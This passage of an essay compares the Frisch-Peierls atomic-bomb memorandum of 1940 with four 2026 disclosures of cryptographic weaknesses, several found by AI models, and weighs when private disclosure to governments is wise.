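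Another reason to expect a secret like this to leak is that the memorandum dealt almost entirely with general principles. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2016), in *Secrecy, verification, and purposeful ignorance*, describes a distinction that opponents of bomb secrecy drew in the 1940s. They thought that governments could reasonably classify specific designs, which depend on engineering choices that others might not make, but that any competent scientist could work out the general principles.

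The most valuable part was also the shortest, the claim that a bomb was feasible. Ord compares the governments to bidders in an auction where the losers also have to pay. Nobody wanted to spend a fortune on a weapon that might not work, so knowing that it would work was worth a great deal. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942, and again immediately after Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima, but within about a week worked out roughly how the bomb functioned.

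A commenter called Jeff used this point against Aaronson's comparison. He argued that Frisch and Peierls were hiding the possibility of a bomb, whereas specialists already accept that a large enough quantum computer could break current encryption. That seems right, and the same distinction applies to AI findings. A finding resembles the memorandum if it shows that an unexpected kind of attack is possible, but not if it makes a known attack cheaper. Knowing that a cheaper version exists may be enough to send others looking for it.

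The defence of secrecy in 1940 is that it had to last only as long as the war. It did last that long against Germany. The Soviet Union, which became an ally in June 1941, did not test a bomb until 1949. Without a declared war, secrecy has no such end point. Ord estimates that even a group with security as good as Los Alamos had would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. He concludes that research on AI safety and control cannot wait until just before the most powerful systems arrive, because rivals would be close behind.

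Long secrecy creates problems of its own. Wellerstein compares it to glue, because a little tends to create a need for more. According to Hatz, the researchers Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage deliberation inside an organisation and the trust that rivals need to cooperate.

### A remedy that was also the danger

Frisch and Peierls had no real defence against an atomic bomb, and their main remedy was for Britain to build one too. Whether this reduced the danger depends on which country's bomb is considered. It gave the Allies some protection against a German monopoly, and Ord thinks racing Germany was reasonable for that reason. But Germany never built a bomb, and the programmes that followed the memorandum helped the Soviet Union build its own sooner.

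Cryptographers' answer to Aaronson is so persuasive because they have a better remedy, which is to replace a weak encryption method with a stronger one. No government can do this alone, because the weak method is used in systems that belong to companies, hospitals, banks and private individuals. Those owners have to know there is a problem, and many will put off an expensive change until they believe it is urgent. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) argues that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave businesses, consumers and the US government itself more exposed. He considers both open research and responsible disclosure essential.

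*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) makes a similar point about synthetic media, such as faked videos, because people who have never heard of them cannot learn to be suspicious. As with encryption, secrecy delays the defence along with the attack.

This should not become a rule to always publish. Suppose an AI system found a simple recipe for a new and deadly virus that needs only equipment many laboratories own. Publishing it would help attackers immediately and defenders very little, because a health agency could not issue a patch. It could only continue its slow work on vaccines and early warning, and try to delay the spread of the recipe.

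Whether to disclose a finding privately should depend on who would have to act to reduce the danger. If a few officials or companies could do it, private disclosure makes sense, at least for a time. If millions of people have to change what they use, someone must eventually tell them, though the warning may not need to include the method. If nobody can do much, the finder should ask what the government will do with the finding besides guard it. After the 1940 memorandum, the government pursued a bomb. A government that learns of a powerful AI technique may also decide that it needs to have the technique before others do.

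### From counter-threat to Hiroshima

Frisch and Peierls had asked for a bomb to deter Germany, the only enemy they named. Germany surrendered in May 1945. In August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no such weapon. By Ord's figures, about 70,000 people died at once in Hiroshima, and the toll reached 140,000 within five months.

The scientists had lost their say over policy long before. When Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, brought the MAUD findings to Roosevelt in 1941, he explained that British scientists also gave advice on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt restricted such questions to a small political committee, and Bush told the atomic scientists not to discuss them. Ord considers this a big mistake because much of the best early thinking about nuclear policy came from scientists.

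Fame did not help much. In 1944 Niels Bohr persuaded Roosevelt that the Allies should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of preventing an arms race. Churchill rejected the idea, and the two leaders then agreed that Bohr should be put under surveillance. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to bomb Japan without first offering it clear terms of surrender. The petition never reached Truman, having gone through James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who opposed it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from the early nuclear years that technical experts can play a critical role but need to be politically savvy, though Bohr's case suggests that even political savvy may not be enough.

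In the governments' defense, Frisch and Peierls had written that they were not competent to judge the bomb's strategic value, and elected leaders had a better claim to decide than two physicists did. Many officials expected an invasion of Japan to kill far more people than the bombs would. Ord accepts that this reasoning made some sense but argues that an invasion was necessary only because the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender. Whichever view is right, the governments did not use the bomb as Frisch and Peierls had proposed, and their method of disclosure gave the two physicists no way to object.

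Frisch later explained why he had not dropped the idea and kept quiet. "We were at war, and the idea was reasonably obvious," he said, and some German scientist had very probably had it too. That is a good reason for not staying silent but a weaker justification for building the bomb, since the idea was apparently less obvious than he thought. The American programme missed it for two years. Peierls spent much of his later life working to limit the weapons he had helped to create. He became president of Britain's Atomic Scientists' Association and took part in the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. Einstein was blunter about his own letter to Roosevelt, saying in 1947 that he "would have done nothing" had he known that the Germans would fail.

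None of them could have known that in 1940, so it would be unfair to judge the decision by its outcome. But someone who makes a dangerous finding today can know that governments change their aims, share projects with allies and continue them after the emergency that justified them has ended. It would be prudent to assume that a government will use a finding for whatever it later considers important.

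With AI, the finder's employer matters as well. Frisch and Peierls were university physicists with nothing to sell, and the state ran the project once officials had the memorandum. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of leading AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because they too make individual decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. A company that reports a dangerous finding to a government normally keeps the finding, the staff who made it and the computers to develop it further, so a researcher there has to predict what both the company and the government will do.

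## The cryptography findings of 2026 as tests of the precedent

Four findings from 2026 tested the argument for private disclosure in practice. Each concerned public-key cryptography, the mathematics that lets strangers exchange secrets and check signatures online. Experts in this field had told Aaronson that his comparison with Frisch and Peierls was wrong. People at Google made one of the discoveries, and AI models made or helped to make the other three. The finders handled them in quite different ways.

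| Finding | What the finders did | What got out | What defenders could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's attack on elliptic curves, March | Consulted the US government and published a proof without the method | A comparable method, after two months | Replace the encryption before a quantum computer can run the attack |
| Anthropic's attack on HAWK, July | Published the attack | Everything, by design | Withdraw the scheme |
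| Anthropic's lattice results, November | Briefed cryptographers and the US government, then published | Rumours and a paper's title | Keep the current standards and watch for better attacks |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's withheld findings, December | Told the US government and kept the methods secret | The probable target, but no method | Replace the encryption as soon as possible |

### Google's proof without a method

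A large enough quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects web traffic and most cryptocurrencies. Nobody has built one, so defenders rely on published estimates of how large it would have to be. On 31 March, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that their team at Google had cut the estimated number of physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine, about twentyfold.

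Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated the resources needed for two versions of the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs up to 1,450 logical qubits but only 70 million gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected group of hundreds of physical qubits, and Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine the running time. Either version could run in minutes on a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits.

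The team consulted the US government and withheld the method. Instead, they published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that they have a solution without revealing it. A cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, so even an unfounded claim about quantum attacks can do damage. Babbush and Neven wanted proof so that their own estimate would not look unfounded.

Craig Gidney, a member of the team, had found the main improvement about a year earlier. He had published similar results before, but in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) he recalls that this time people questioned whether he should publish. He thought it possible, though less likely than not, that code-breaking quantum computers would exist within years. Some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their encryption by then. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and the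 team did not expect it to protect the method for even a year.

Within two weeks, the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* that it had used mistakes in Google's checking code to forge a proof of an attack better than Google's on every measure, with no Toffoli gates at all. The original code accepted the forgery as genuine. Google corrected the code, and its scientific claims stood. But because Google had withheld its method, specialists could not read and judge it, and outsiders had to trust software that turned out to be faulty. Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had published that software.

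On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published a method with similar resource requirements and slightly fewer Toffoli gates. He never saw what the Google team was withholding, but his rediscovery was not quite independent because he worked from the team's earlier papers, one of which had appeared four months before the proof. Gidney had expected something like it. Quantum programs for quite different purposes share building blocks, so a team that wants to hide one improvement has to hide others as well.

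Gidney now thinks the team should simply have published, for three reasons. First, announcing a secret draws attention to it, and quantum computing is such a small field that wide attention could multiply the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. Someone had already started a public contest on the same calculation because of the Google paper. Second, a solution is easier to find when people know it exists. Third, criminals and hostile governments can learn from a zero-knowledge proof whom to coerce, which would matter a great deal once machines could run the attack.

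These are good reasons not to announce a secret, but they hardly apply when nobody has announced one. Frisch and Peierls hid that a small bomb was possible, whereas Google announced that an attack needing fewer resources was possible and hid only the method. Google thus gave up the part of the secret that had been most valuable in 1940. Saying nothing in public would have protected the method for longer, but cryptocurrency owners would have kept planning around an estimate of the resources needed for an attack that was twenty times too high, and no government can move their coins for them.

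Schrottenloher's paper did little harm, because no existing machine can run the attack. The paper is evidence of how briefly a method stays secret once specialists know it exists, but much weaker evidence of the damage done when a usable method becomes public.

### HAWK and the case for publishing

HAWK was a digital signature scheme and a candidate for a US standard in post-quantum cryptography, the encryption and signature methods designed to resist attack by quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With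 Claude* (2026).

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so attackers gained nothing from the publication, and future users avoided a weak standard. Standards bodies hold long public reviews so that people will attack the candidates before anyone depends on them. Telling a government in secret would have left other reviewers spending time on a broken scheme.

The time the discovery took matters for harder cases, too. If a model and one researcher can find in 60 hours what reviewers missed for two years, a finder who keeps such a result secret should expect others to reach it soon, at least once comparable models are widely available.

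### The lattice papers and the guessed title

Anthropic's next result concerned the main post-quantum standards, which people had already begun to use. These standards depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in many dimensions. Nobody knows how to solve these problems efficiently. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured versions of them in quasi-polynomial time, which means the work grows only a little faster than it does for problems that computer scientists regard as tractable.

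According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), before publishing the results Anthropic shared them with the US government and the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers. Many cryptographers were briefed, and by late November newspapers had picked up rumours of an AI breakthrough. One of those briefed, Charles Hoskinson, posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title, a kind of fingerprint that would let him prove later that he had known it. But anyone can check a guess against a hash, and Michael DeBono used two AI models to try plausible titles until one matched. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) printed the title on 30 November and remarked that cryptographers would find it pretty self-explanatory. Anthropic published the results later that day.

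The panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the algorithm does not break the US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum methods. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, also remained confident in its standards. Aaronson, who wrote before the papers appeared, also saw no immediate danger but expected the field to retreat to less structured lattices, which need larger keys. The panel had the advantage of having seen the work, but it shared Aaronson's concern about how much the attack might improve.

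The confidential review was useful because it made an expert assessment available almost as soon as the papers were. Its drawback was that for several days people knew AI had found something but could not learn what. When Aaronson acknowledged the rumours in reply to readers' questions, strangers accused him of spreading panic, and one demanded that his university fire him. He could not understand why Anthropic, with no imminent threat to manage, had not released the paper once the rumours began.

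Peierls could limit the memorandum to one carbon copy because he wanted a few officials to act on it. A company that wants a thorough technical review has to tell more people, and any of them may reveal something by accident. For a result with no immediate use to an attacker, it seems better to plan a short review and publish at the first serious leak.

In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, Schneier (2026) tried to calm readers by pointing out that a result can astonish cryptographers without breaking anyone's communications. That was true of the lattice algorithm. But Aaronson had also heard rumours that companies were holding findings about encryption already in use, and those rumours had some basis.

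### The warnings of 2 December

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been in private talks with the Trump administration since the summer. The companies had told officials that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, and this stayed secret for months.

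On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The NSA described these, together with the prospect of quantum computers, as a "significant threat" and told owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, in a joint statement with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office, it said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

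The two messages are compatible, though readers may understandably find them confusing. Adversaries can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, and owners may have to replace hardware that has its cryptography built in. An organisation with secrets that must last for decades therefore has to act well before anyone can use an attack. But "immediate and widespread" is also a careful phrase, which would be accurate if an attack were practical today against only a few targets.

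The agencies named no affected algorithm, so outsiders studied the accompanying NSA guidance for clues. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the methods the agency wanted removed with those it would tolerate for a while, and concluded that the very widely used 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He may be right, but Matishak and Martin point out that none of the listed methods is approved for national security systems anyway, so their listing is weaker evidence than it looks. Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, thought that no public evidence favoured any one explanation.

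The episode shows how difficult it is to warn people about a weakness without revealing where it is. If the NSA tells system owners which methods to replace first, attackers learn where to look, but if it is vague, owners have to guess. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing but could not share all the details, and advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, the other main older method, were at risk. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worried that without solid information people would rush their upgrades and take down important systems.

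On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the US government. The companies would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They added that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and had nothing to do with the lattice papers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed some of this independently of the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat.

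The companies' timetable may be the most informative thing they published. Both had expected to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. An order that President Trump signed in June gives US agencies until 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, and British guidance sets January 2031 for high-priority work. NIST has promised a faster schedule. The companies' haste suggests that people who know the details consider the old deadlines too late. It does not prove that the danger is close, because AI companies have more money and engineers than most organisations.

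### The request to stop looking

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied, and the joint statement does not mention a pause. The sources also described proposed rules under which people in the industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the NSA would get a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory.

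VandeHei reports an official worry that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress. The spying of Cairncross and Fuchs makes this fear reasonable, and a company can limit what there is to steal if it stops improving an attack.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, made the opposing case that week in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her essay in their statement, adding that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". By some estimates Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones, and the pause had already delayed Anthropic by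 nearly two months.

Goldwasser's argument is strongest for research that tests the new standards. The world is about to depend on post-quantum methods, and the lattice papers provide the kind of scrutiny those methods need. If a pause covered such work, defenders would be rushing to adopt replacements that they had stopped checking. The argument is weaker for research that refines a known attack on the old methods. Defenders already know they must replace those methods, so a more practical attack would mostly help them estimate how much time they have left, while giving a thief something close to a usable tool.

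### How the December disclosures compare with 1940

This case is the closest of the four to the memorandum. The finders told their government before the public, withheld the method, and worried that foreign rivals might find it too. But the NSA and the companies did not mention Frisch and Peierls in their announcements, so the comparison is an outside observation, not evidence of how they reasoned.

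The largest difference is that a replacement already exists, whereas Frisch and Peierls could suggest little beyond building the same weapon. NIST had approved the first post-quantum standards before the companies found anything. But many private owners, a large number of them outside the United States, have to install the new methods, and no government could ask them all to act in secret. British officials kept the bomb from the public throughout the war because they needed only a limited number of scientists and factories. American officials kept the companies' findings secret for a few months and then had to reveal that they existed. According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected, and they welcomed it.

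The companies also had better evidence than Frisch and Peierls about who else might know. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, and Google was making progress. It is unclear from the statement whether Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weakness, but either way the knowledge was not very rare, so secrecy could give defenders only a little time.

The government also has its own interest, because the NSA could protect people from a weakness or use it against foreign targets. Soghoian asks whether the agency knew about these weaknesses before the companies did, which only people with access to classified information can answer. The NSA's public advice counts in its favour, since every system that moves to stronger cryptography becomes harder for the agency to read. But outsiders cannot tell what it did with the findings between the summer and December.

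So far the companies have kept more influence than Frisch and Peierls had. By their own account, they worked closely with officials on what to disclose and when. The proposed rules could take much of that influence away from researchers as well as executives. Britain classified Frisch and Peierls's own work and then forbade them to read it. US AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and one of the Reuters sources said the US government could do the same to some of the non-American cryptographers.
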